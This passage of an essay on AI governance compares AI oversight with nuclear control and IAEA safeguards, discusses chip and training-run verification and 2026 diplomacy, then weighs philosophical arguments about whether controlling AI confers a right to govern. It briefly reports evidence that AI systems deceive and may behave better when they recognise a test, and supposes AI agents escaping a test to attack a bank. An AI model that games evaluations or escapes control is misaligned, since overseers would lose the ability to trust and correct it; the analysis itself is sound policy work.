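Civilian control gave opponents of new weapons a hearing. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Truman, who had the authority to overrule them, ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Civilians made every decision, and they still produced a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb the army had built. Keeping AI out of weapons therefore requires rules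 about what civilians may build, as well as civilian control.

The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency. A public body that both trained AI models and judged their safety would have the same conflict of interest.

### An international owner for the dangerous steps

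While Congress debated McMahon's bill, the State Department was working out how to stop other countries from building bombs. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led a committee on the subject, and David Lilienthal, soon to be the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led its advisers, who included Oppenheimer. Their report came out in March 1946.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check for violations. A country needs much the same plants to make reactor fuel as to make bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. Governments would keep competing to build the plants because each would suspect the others. The report also doubted that talented scientists would want to spend their careers policing.

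It proposed instead that no country should perform the dangerous steps. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that produced fissionable material, and do the research on explosives. Countries could still do safe work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to determine its purpose, because its existence would break the rules.

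The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain little advantage. The seizure would also warn other countries, perhaps a year before the offender had a usable bomb. But part of the plan relied on "denaturing" plutonium by mixing in other isotopes to spoil it for weapons, and this gave much less protection than the advisers expected.

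Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. Acheson thought this pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Baruch kept the provision that the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once international control was working.

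The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls later. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's position on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, and American bomb tests in the Pacific during the talks made agreement harder. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused any version of the plan. The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while they still had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm before anyone could check that it was doing the same.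 A country that leads in AI will probably also prefer to keep its lead until inspections begin, and its rivals will have the same reason to object.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a much more modest body. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, an arrangement close to the one Acheson and Lilienthal rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the agency check that they are not making any. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers keep their arsenals and let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose.

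A country under full safeguards first declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps stock records. If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. Inspectors visit to weigh and measure samples. If they find only 109 kg, they have to work out whether the missing kilogram is a measuring error or a theft.

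Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency judge how serious a loss of nuclear material is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly they should detect a loss of that size.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month (3 months in spent fuel) |
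| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some physicists consider these figures too high, because a skilled designer can make a bomb with less. They are still useful for judging a stockpile. In June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

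Accounting has limits in a big plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. So the agency also uses cameras, tamper-proof seals and surprise visits. These measures cover only plants that a country has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

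The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish violations. Its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had not told the truth about its plutonium. Governments failed to stop the programme despite this warning, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

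### What an AI inspector would count

| Part of the system | Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nuclear material and plants | Advanced chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Unit of account | Kilograms | Chips, and the number of calculations in a training run |
| Inspectors | IAEA staff | An international body, or national institutes checking one another |
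| Diversion | Material leaves peaceful use | Chips disappear, a data centre runs undeclared training, or someone copies a model |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, only a few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can physically count them. But chips are not used up, so a government that declares 100,000 of them has told inspectors little about what those chips will do next month.

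Inspectors would therefore also have to track training runs and the number of calculations each one takes. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A chip like Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A thousand of these chips would reach the limit in 29 days, and 100,000 would reach it in seven hours. An inspector who came once a month, as inspectors do for plutonium, could miss more than a hundred such runs between visits, so AI inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously.

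Any such limit also goes out of date, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as dangerous in 2046 as in 2026. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the number of calculations needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the number falls to an eighth in two years, and the thousand chips could train an equally capable model in under four days. Somebody would need the authority to keep lowering the limit, and every reduction would restrict more universities and small companies.

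### What can be checked now

Inspectors can already find large data centres from satellite photographs, building permits and electricity use, but can't see what the machines inside are doing. Finding individual chips is harder. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Because the number is so uncertain, a register of chips would be incomplete from the start.

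Timing a chip's reply to a signal can help to show where the chip is. Light takes a millisecond to travel about 200 km through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers by December 2025. The software can't locate a chip that isn't connected to the network, and it doesn't identify the user, who may be renting the chip from another continent. In November 2026 the American government took steps to stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

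*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for checking what chips do. The plan combines security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people, such as whistleblowers. A monitoring device could, for instance, record the data passing between chips. The developer would then declare what the chips had been calculating, and inspectors would repeat some of the steps on machines they trusted to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the steps were undeclared work, repeating 300 steps chosen at random would catch at least one undeclared step 95% of the time.

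Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually check large-scale AI development with several independent methods, so that the system would still work if one failed. But engineers have not yet built many of the devices or tested them against a government trying hard to cheat. Inspectors would also have to learn enough to do their job without learning how to copy the model.

Even if all the devices worked, inspectors could easily miss a small training run on scattered chips, or a researcher's idea for making training cheaper. They would also find it very hard to track a model once it was on a classified military network. Even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and a foreign inspector would be unlikely to get better access.

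Testing the models themselves is not a complete substitute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke in July of growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, which nuclear material cannot do, the result may be a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

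### Four kinds of international body

The proposal with the most political support is for an inspection agency. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

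Others would rather have governments build AI together. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European-led laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes much further and proposes making one international laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

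The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, wants nobody to build it until they can do so safely. It has drafted a treaty, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
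| Inspection agency | Potentially all UN members | Sets standards, enables verification, and convenes governments when AI reaches agreed levels of capability | Not yet specified |
| Joint laboratory | European countries and trusted partners | Builds and studies AI, with no authority over other developers | None over outsiders |
| Single developer | Participating governments | Has the sole right to develop the most advanced AI | Members forbid such work everywhere else |
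| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Tracks chips, and bans large training runs and dangerous research | Sanctions and, in the last resort, action to disable a violator's facilities |

The inspection agency requires the least of governments, which helps explain why 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa, had signed the appeal by 23 September. The United States, China and Britain had not signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Stubb would like the agency to belong to the UN but told Politico he was keeping other options open so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub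 control uman”*.

A laboratory like CERN would do more to separate AI from military work. CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results. But if an AI laboratory published a powerful model, armies could use it for free, and if it kept the model secret, it would lose much of what people admire about CERN. Money is another obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its proposed laboratory would need at least €30 billion in its first three years, whereas the European Commission started a much smaller research scheme in November 2025 with about €107 million.

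MIRI's draft is the only one of these proposals with worked-out numbers. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It would also require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s running undetected could do about 2 × 10²³ calculations a year, so a cheat would need five years to reach the limit. This leaves a wide margin for error, but it would put many small companies and university departments under inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

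### Copies, shared uses and the power of the controller

Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. If a spy copies an AI model, the original stays where it was, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

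This is why most plans for verification concentrate on chips and training, where inspectors could intervene before a dangerous model exists. Monitoring chips remains useful after a model has been built, because a thief with a stolen model and a few machines could run only a small number of copies. Running the thousands of copies that might win a cyberwar would require a data centre.

Civilian and military AI are harder to tell apart than civilian and military uranium. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%, so an inspector who finds 90% uranium has good reason to be alarmed. An inspector could establish that a company had used 10²⁵ calculations to train an AI model, but that figure would not show whether the company would sell the model to a hospital or an army.

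Acheson and Lilienthal avoided a similar problem by asking how dangerous an activity was and ignoring its purpose. The same approach would treat every very large training run as dangerous, even if a cancer charity had paid for it. Verification of this kind could slow a race in which rivals cut their own safety to stay ahead. But it wouldn't keep AI out of weapons, because armies could still use any model below the size limit. Armies might also be exempt from inspection, as the nuclear powers' arsenals are. The diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have not proposed inspections to fill that gap.

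The single international developer would end the competition between developers that Leo blames for much of the danger, but it would do so by putting all the most capable AI in one organisation, whose managers would have more technical power than any company has now. Acheson and Lilienthal could limit such power by spreading plants around the world, so that a country that seized one would not have the others. Spreading out copies of a model would not give the same protection, because a government that seized one copy would have the whole model. The developer could instead encrypt its models and divide the key among, say, five governments, so that at least three would have to agree before anyone could run them. This would protect against theft by one government, but not by a coalition of three.

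Someone then has to decide what the developer builds and for whom. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and MacAskill suggest learning from an earlier international monopoly, the satellite network that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American share was about 61% at first. The United States joined because it would stay in charge, and the others because they would get satellites sooner than they could have built them. An AI developer run on these terms might well attract America's allies, but China would see it as an American project with foreign shareholders. If every country had one vote instead, the United States would probably not join.

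Inspectors hold power too, even if they never train a model. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse, because equipment that can detect a forbidden training run might also help someone spy on or shut down a competitor. A body that only inspects is still easier to accept than one that owns everything, because a government can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, though this also makes the body weaker.

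### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump and Xi in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI".

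If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese bank, for example, a prompt warning through the channel might keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But a week before the presidents met again, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel in general terms. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would later help inspectors, who will need to agree on what a dangerous model is.

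After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne reports that he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of any "major military operation". An air campaign is a major operation but a strike on a single truck is not, so under the second, narrower wording, software could choose the truck as a target.

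VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement goes further than the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024, but so far it depends entirely on trust.

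The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither side appears to have announced a result by the start of December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States' effort to keep advanced chips out of China makes verification harder. If China gave inspectors an honest list of its chips, American officials could use it to find smugglers.

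The UN has no power to inspect anything either, but its work on AI now has a timetable. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and confined both to non-military uses. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first dialogue in Geneva. In September it published a shorter paper on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In that paper, the panel argued that governments should act before scientists fully understand how such systems fail, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

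At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The summit was never meant to negotiate rules, Goldberg writes in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so the United States looks unlikely to sign such a framework while he is in office.

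The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to find "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments still disagree about what kind of institution they want, if any.

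Finland, Norway and their supporters could move faster outside the UN. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that governments quickly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. These countries could set up a similar body for AI and begin training inspectors at once. Unless the United States and China joined, though, its inspectors would have no right to enter most of the companies that train the most capable models.

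## Why holding power does not by itself give a right to govern

Inspectors could limit what AI companies build. In paragraph 110, Leo also denies that building AI gives anyone a right to govern. The classic argument for his view is more than 250 years old.

### Rousseau on the right of the strongest

A ruler who depends on force alone has to worry about the day when someone stronger arrives. He would be safer if his subjects thought they had a duty to obey him, as Rousseau observes in *The Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau asks whether strength could ever create such a duty, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

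1. Suppose force creates right, so that the strongest person is entitled to rule simply because he is the strongest.
2. If force is the only source of the right, the right goes wherever the force goes. Whoever overpowers the ruler becomes entitled to rule in his place.
3. A subject who can disobey without punishment is then entitled to disobey, because the ruler's force doesn't reach her.
4. The supposed right therefore binds only people who have no choice, and they would obey anyway.
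5. To obey because one has no choice is necessity, or at best prudence, and neither is a duty.
6. A real right to govern includes a duty to obey, even for people who could get away with disobeying.
7. So force alone does not create a right to govern.

Rousseau imagines a robber with a pistol stopping a traveller at the edge of a wood. The traveller has to hand over his purse, but if he could hide it, he would have no moral duty to give it up.

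The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes that some philosophers take authority to mean only that a state is justified in making and enforcing rules, not that people have a duty to obey. Even in this weaker sense, the robber has no right to govern, because his pistol doesn't justify his orders.

Rousseau's argument leaves open whether something other than force, such as skill or good results, could give a right to govern. A patient with a competent doctor has a reason to take her medicine even if she could secretly pour it down the sink. Skill can therefore give people a reason to comply even when they could disobey unnoticed, which force cannot do. But having a reason to take advice does not by itself create a duty to obey.

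### A company that runs the benefits office

Suppose a country hires a company to run its benefits office. The company's AI system reads each claim, checks it against tax and medical records, and decides how much to pay. After ten years, the ministry has let its own caseworkers go and couldn't pay anyone without the system. The law requires only that claimants make "reasonable efforts" to find work. The company decides that this means 20 job applications a month, and its system stops paying people who send fewer.

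Claimants comply because they need the money. If they also have a duty to send 20 applications, that duty must come from something other than the company's control of the payments.

### Consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody is subject to another person's commands without consenting. On this view, consent works much like a promise. Locke also thought nobody could consent to give a government the power to enslave its subjects or deliberately make them poor.

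Every claimant ticked a box to accept the company's terms, but a claimant who leaves the box empty can't pay her rent. David Hume compared people in this position to a man carried aboard a ship against his will. He can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

People are often bound by agreements they made to avoid something terrible, so Hume's comparison doesn't settle the matter. A soldier who surrenders to save his life has still promised to stop fighting. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer raises a different problem, which is whether the person seeking consent has the standing to ask for it. If the chairman of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. If a window washer proposes the same date, their silence doesn't commit them, because he has no standing to ask. The company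 is like the window washer unless somebody has already authorised it to set the terms on which people receive public money.

Consent is a demanding standard for governments too. Hardly anyone has agreed to the authority of the state they were born in, and the philosopher A. John Simmons concludes that existing states lack legitimacy. Someone who objects to the company only because claimants never freely consented would have to object to the ministry too.

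### Fair procedure

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from disagreement among citizens. Some think benefits should reward past work and others think they should go to whoever needs them most, but the office can use only one formula. He argues that the fair solution is a procedure that gives each citizen an equal say. A citizen who ignores the result because she disagrees with it claims more say than everyone else, so on his account she has a duty to obey even if the majority chose the worse formula.

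Claimants would be obliged to send 20 applications if parliament had made the rule, or if it had given the company limited, revocable power to make such rules. In the second case, the company would be using parliament's authority, as an official does. In the example, the company was given the power to process claims and used it to make law. It makes no difference that parliament might have passed an identical rule, because the voters had no part in this one.

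Critics ask why an equal say should matter more than other kinds of justice. Suppose parliament votes for a harsh cut, and the company quietly adjusts its system to spare the poorest families. Many people would prefer the company's version. Christiano answers that citizens disagree about what is harsh and any of them may be mistaken, but they can all recognize a fair vote as fair. He also accepts that a majority has no authority to destroy the basic equality of citizens.

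Automation can also weaken the authority of a properly elected government. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies endanger the state's right to govern through law when they use AI in ways that weaken reason-giving, public participation, record-keeping and appeals. If the ministry itself ran the system and could tell a claimant only that the computer had refused her claim, parliament's approval of the system would not fully answer her complaint.

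### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made it much easier for a capable outsider to qualify as an authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers with what he calls the service conception. On this view, a person is normally under someone else's authority if she will probably do better at acting on the reasons she already has by following their instructions than by relying on her own judgment. Her reasons include her duties to other people, so a system that stopped her from claiming too much could also be serving her.

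Suppose a claimant faces 100 yes-or-no questions about benefit law, such as whether she must report a gift from her brother. She would get 70 right on her own, and an AI system would get 95 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 32 questions, and the system will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she still gets only 70 right. She benefits only if its answer replaces her own judgment. This is why Raz thinks that an authority's instructions replace most of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them.

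Raz's account is the hardest one for Leo's claim because it doesn't require an election or anyone's consent, and a very capable AI system might pass its test for millions of people. Raz also sets some practical conditions, which *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes. An authority must be able to communicate its instructions, and people must be able to tell what those instructions are without weighing all the reasons again. An AI system can meet both conditions by sending a letter with the instruction "Report the gift by Friday."

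Raz's test is harder for the system's owner to pass. It requires an authority to base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people it instructs. Suppose the company that owns the system earns a share of whatever the office saves, and tells the system to refuse doubtful claims. Those refusals would serve the company's reasons, not the claimants'. The company can't cite the system's good record to justify instructions that make that record worse.

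### How far Raz's test reaches

Raz himself limits the test, because in some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for someone than he would choose himself. The benefits system might likewise predict correctly that a claimant would be better off if she left her sick mother and moved to a city with more jobs, but the decision should still be hers.

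Authority of this kind also varies by person and by subject. A system that is more reliable on benefit law than most claimants has no authority over a welfare lawyer who is more reliable still, and it has none over anybody's taxes. For this reason, Raz doubts that states have all the authority they claim, and a company with one good product would have far less.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks the test measures the wrong thing. His example is a financial adviser whose client would be richer if she always did what he told her. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she doesn't owe him obedience and he can't demand it. Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) calls the benefits of obeying "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Raz replies that someone can have the power to impose duties without having a right to rule. If Raz is correct, a company could pass his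 test and still lack the right that Leo denies it.

Christiano offers a more extreme example. George hates the Nazis, but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he'll do it worse than anybody else they could find. Following their orders badly slows production more than anything else he could do. By Raz's test, the Nazis therefore have authority over George, which seems absurd. The example suggests that obeying someone can be useful even when that person has no authority, at least when the arrangement as a whole is unjust.

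Democracy is also hard for Raz to explain. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that good outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. The welfare lawyer may know better than parliament what the rule should be, but most democrats would say she still has to follow parliament's rule.

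Somebody also has to check that the system really does help claimants, and this gets harder as AI improves. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people who are far less capable than an authority may be unable to judge its performance. They can count how many refusals a court overturned, but may not be able to tell whether a 30-year pension plan was wise. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that patients can reasonably accept medical advice from an AI system that nobody can explain, because trials show how often it is right, there are grounds for trust, and the doctors want what the patients want. These conditions are often missing when a system exercises power over people.

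### Why a kind controller is not enough

Suppose the company is honest, its system is excellent, and no claimant has lost a deserved payment. The chief executive can still change the rules tonight, and nobody can stop her. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she dominates the claimants. By his definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), one person dominates another to the extent that she has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. The definition doesn't require her to use that capacity.

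Claimants who understand that their income depends on the company's goodwill will try to keep it. One might delete an angry post about the company, or thank it for a payment the law already entitled her to, even though nobody has threatened her. Her position resembles that of a slave whose comfort depends on the mood of a kind master.

Non-domination is compatible with holding power. The same company could run the same system without dominating anyone if claimants could appeal to a court that understood the system, if the company needed parliament's approval to change a rule, and if the ministry could replace the company within a few months. With these checks, the company could still refuse a claim, but not at will or with impunity.

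Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of this idea, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the executive will certainly never misuse her power, they see little loss of freedom. Such certainty is rare in practice, since companies change owners and executives retire. A 1% chance each year that someone abuses the power adds up to about 18% over 20 years. This reply depends on risk, so it wouldn't apply to an AI controller that could never be corrupted. People who accepted such a controller would be safe but not in charge, and Pettit's supporters think they would still have lost something important. Readers who care only about outcomes will probably disagree.

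The usual checks on power could also stop working. Rost considers a future superintelligence with a limited role in government and tests it against six requirements, including accountability, non-domination and the ability to correct it. He finds that checks that normally back each other up begin to fail together, because courts, auditors and legislators all need to understand what they oversee. Today's benefits software is far from superintelligent, but a ministry without caseworkers has already lost some of its ability to understand what it oversees.

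### Lazar's three questions

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, turns many of these concerns into three questions about any use of AI to exercise power: what the power is for, how people use it and who holds it. The benefits company would have to answer all three.

| Question | Lazar's standard | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| What is the power for? | Substantive justification | The right people get the right amounts |
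| How do people use it? | Procedural legitimacy | It treats like cases alike, explains its decisions, hears appeals, and faces dismissal for persistent misconduct |
| Who holds it? | Proper authority | Its right to decide comes from the people the office serves |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. The company might pay everyone correctly and add an excellent appeals service, but it would still be making rules that parliament should make. Lazar thinks much of the work on "aligned" or "safe" AI addresses only the first question. He accepts that the good a system does may sometimes outweigh the objections to who runs it and how, though it doesn't remove them.

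His best example of the third question comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted smartphone apps to help trace people who had been near an infected person. The apps needed software from Apple and Google to work well, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not assist human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice instead. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this question too.

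Lazar also suggests measuring power by how much it affects people, how many areas of their lives it reaches, and how concentrated it is. Automation sharply increases concentration. If 500 caseworkers handle 2,000 claims each and one of them misreads the law, the mistake affects 2,000 people, whereas the same mistake in a single system that handles all the claims affects a million.

In a lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI labs could consider themselves democratically authorised to build such disruptive technology at all. A lab could fairly answer that inventors don't normally need a vote, provided people are free to refuse its product. That answer is a poor one when the product determines whether people can pay their rent.

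### Hobbes and effective control

Thomas Hobbes gave the strongest argument for the opposite view. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the English Parliament executed the king at the end of a civil war, when people had to decide whether to obey the new rulers. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience to whoever can protect them, and only as long as the protection lasts. Fair procedures and rights are worth little in a country where nobody can stop armed gangs, so on his view effective power has to come first. Applied to the benefits office, his argument favours the company, which pays people, over a ministry that no longer can.

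International law offers some support for treating whoever controls a country as its government. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two and a half years. The next government cancelled his dealings with British companies, and the dispute went to William Howard Taft for arbitration. In 1923 Taft decided that Tinoco's regime had been a real government because it had controlled the country, even though it broke the constitution and Britain had never recognised it. States have often used effective control to decide which governments to recognise, since they need to know who can keep a treaty or protect an embassy.

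Both arguments show that power is necessary for governing, but not that it is sufficient. A surgeon needs steady hands, but steady hands don't entitle anyone to operate. Similarly, a ministry that can't pay any claims may have lost its practical authority over benefits, but it doesn't follow that whoever can pay them is entitled to make the rules.

Even Hobbes thought a conqueror gains the right to govern only when the conquered agree to obey in return for their lives, though he counted agreements made in fear as valid. Someone who rejects that view of consent can still hold that a ruler's protection justifies obedience, but then a powerful ruler who protects nobody has no claim to obedience.

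Taft's ruling settled whether the acts of Tinoco's regime could bind Costa Rica in its dealings with foreigners. It didn't establish that Costa Ricans had a moral duty to obey him. Even in international law, control isn't always enough. Iraq controlled Kuwait in August 1990, but the UN Security Council declared the annexation void. In 1994 the Council authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president, although the officers who had overthrown him controlled the country.

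Simmons imagines a state that seizes part of another and then governs it well. Most people feel that the invader still has no right to rule there. Defenders of authority based on results reply that real invaders nearly always treat people badly, which may explain the feeling. The benefits company is a cleaner test. It used no violence and pays everyone on time, so if its rule-making still seems wrong, bad treatment can't be the reason.

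Hobbes's argument is most persuasive in an emergency. If the government collapsed and only the company could pay three million pensions, people would have good reason not to disrupt its work, and the company would be justified in setting a timetable for payments. That would not give it a right to decide how generous pensions should be, or to stay in charge once an elected government could take over.

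### The older Catholic line

The Christian writer Augustine made a similar distinction long before Rousseau. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, he asks, "Justice being taken away, then, what are kingdoms but great robberies?" A band of robbers already has a leader, rules and an agreed way to divide the loot, he argues. If it grows until it can hold cities, people start calling it a kingdom, although its members are as greedy as before and have only gained impunity. Liberty Fund's *St. Augustine states that kingdoms without justice are mere robberies* also includes his story of a pirate who, brought before Alexander the Great, saw no difference between them except scale.

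Rousseau and Pope John XXIII both rejected the idea that Saint Paul's line "there is no power but from God" justifies every ruler. Rousseau argued that sickness comes from God too, and people still call the doctor. In his encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII followed the early Christian preacher John Chrysostom in taking Paul to mean authority in general, not each individual ruler. The pope called authority "before all else a moral force" and accepted that people may choose their rulers and form of government.

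But John XXIII did not think human choice is the only source of authority, and he held that a government's decrees are not binding if they violate human rights. If parliament passed a law by a fair majority to deny benefits to a religious minority, and the company's system applied it without error, he would have said nobody had a duty to obey the law.

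## Arguments for rule by those who lead in technology

People who lead in technology rarely say that this entitles them to rule. More often they say that their company or country should lead in AI. Some add that the leader should decide how everyone else uses it, and a few would let the leader govern other people. An argument for one of these positions may not support the others. For example, a country could lead the world in making vaccines without deciding who may buy them, and it could decide who may buy them without governing the buyers.

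### Plato's navigator and Mill's extra votes

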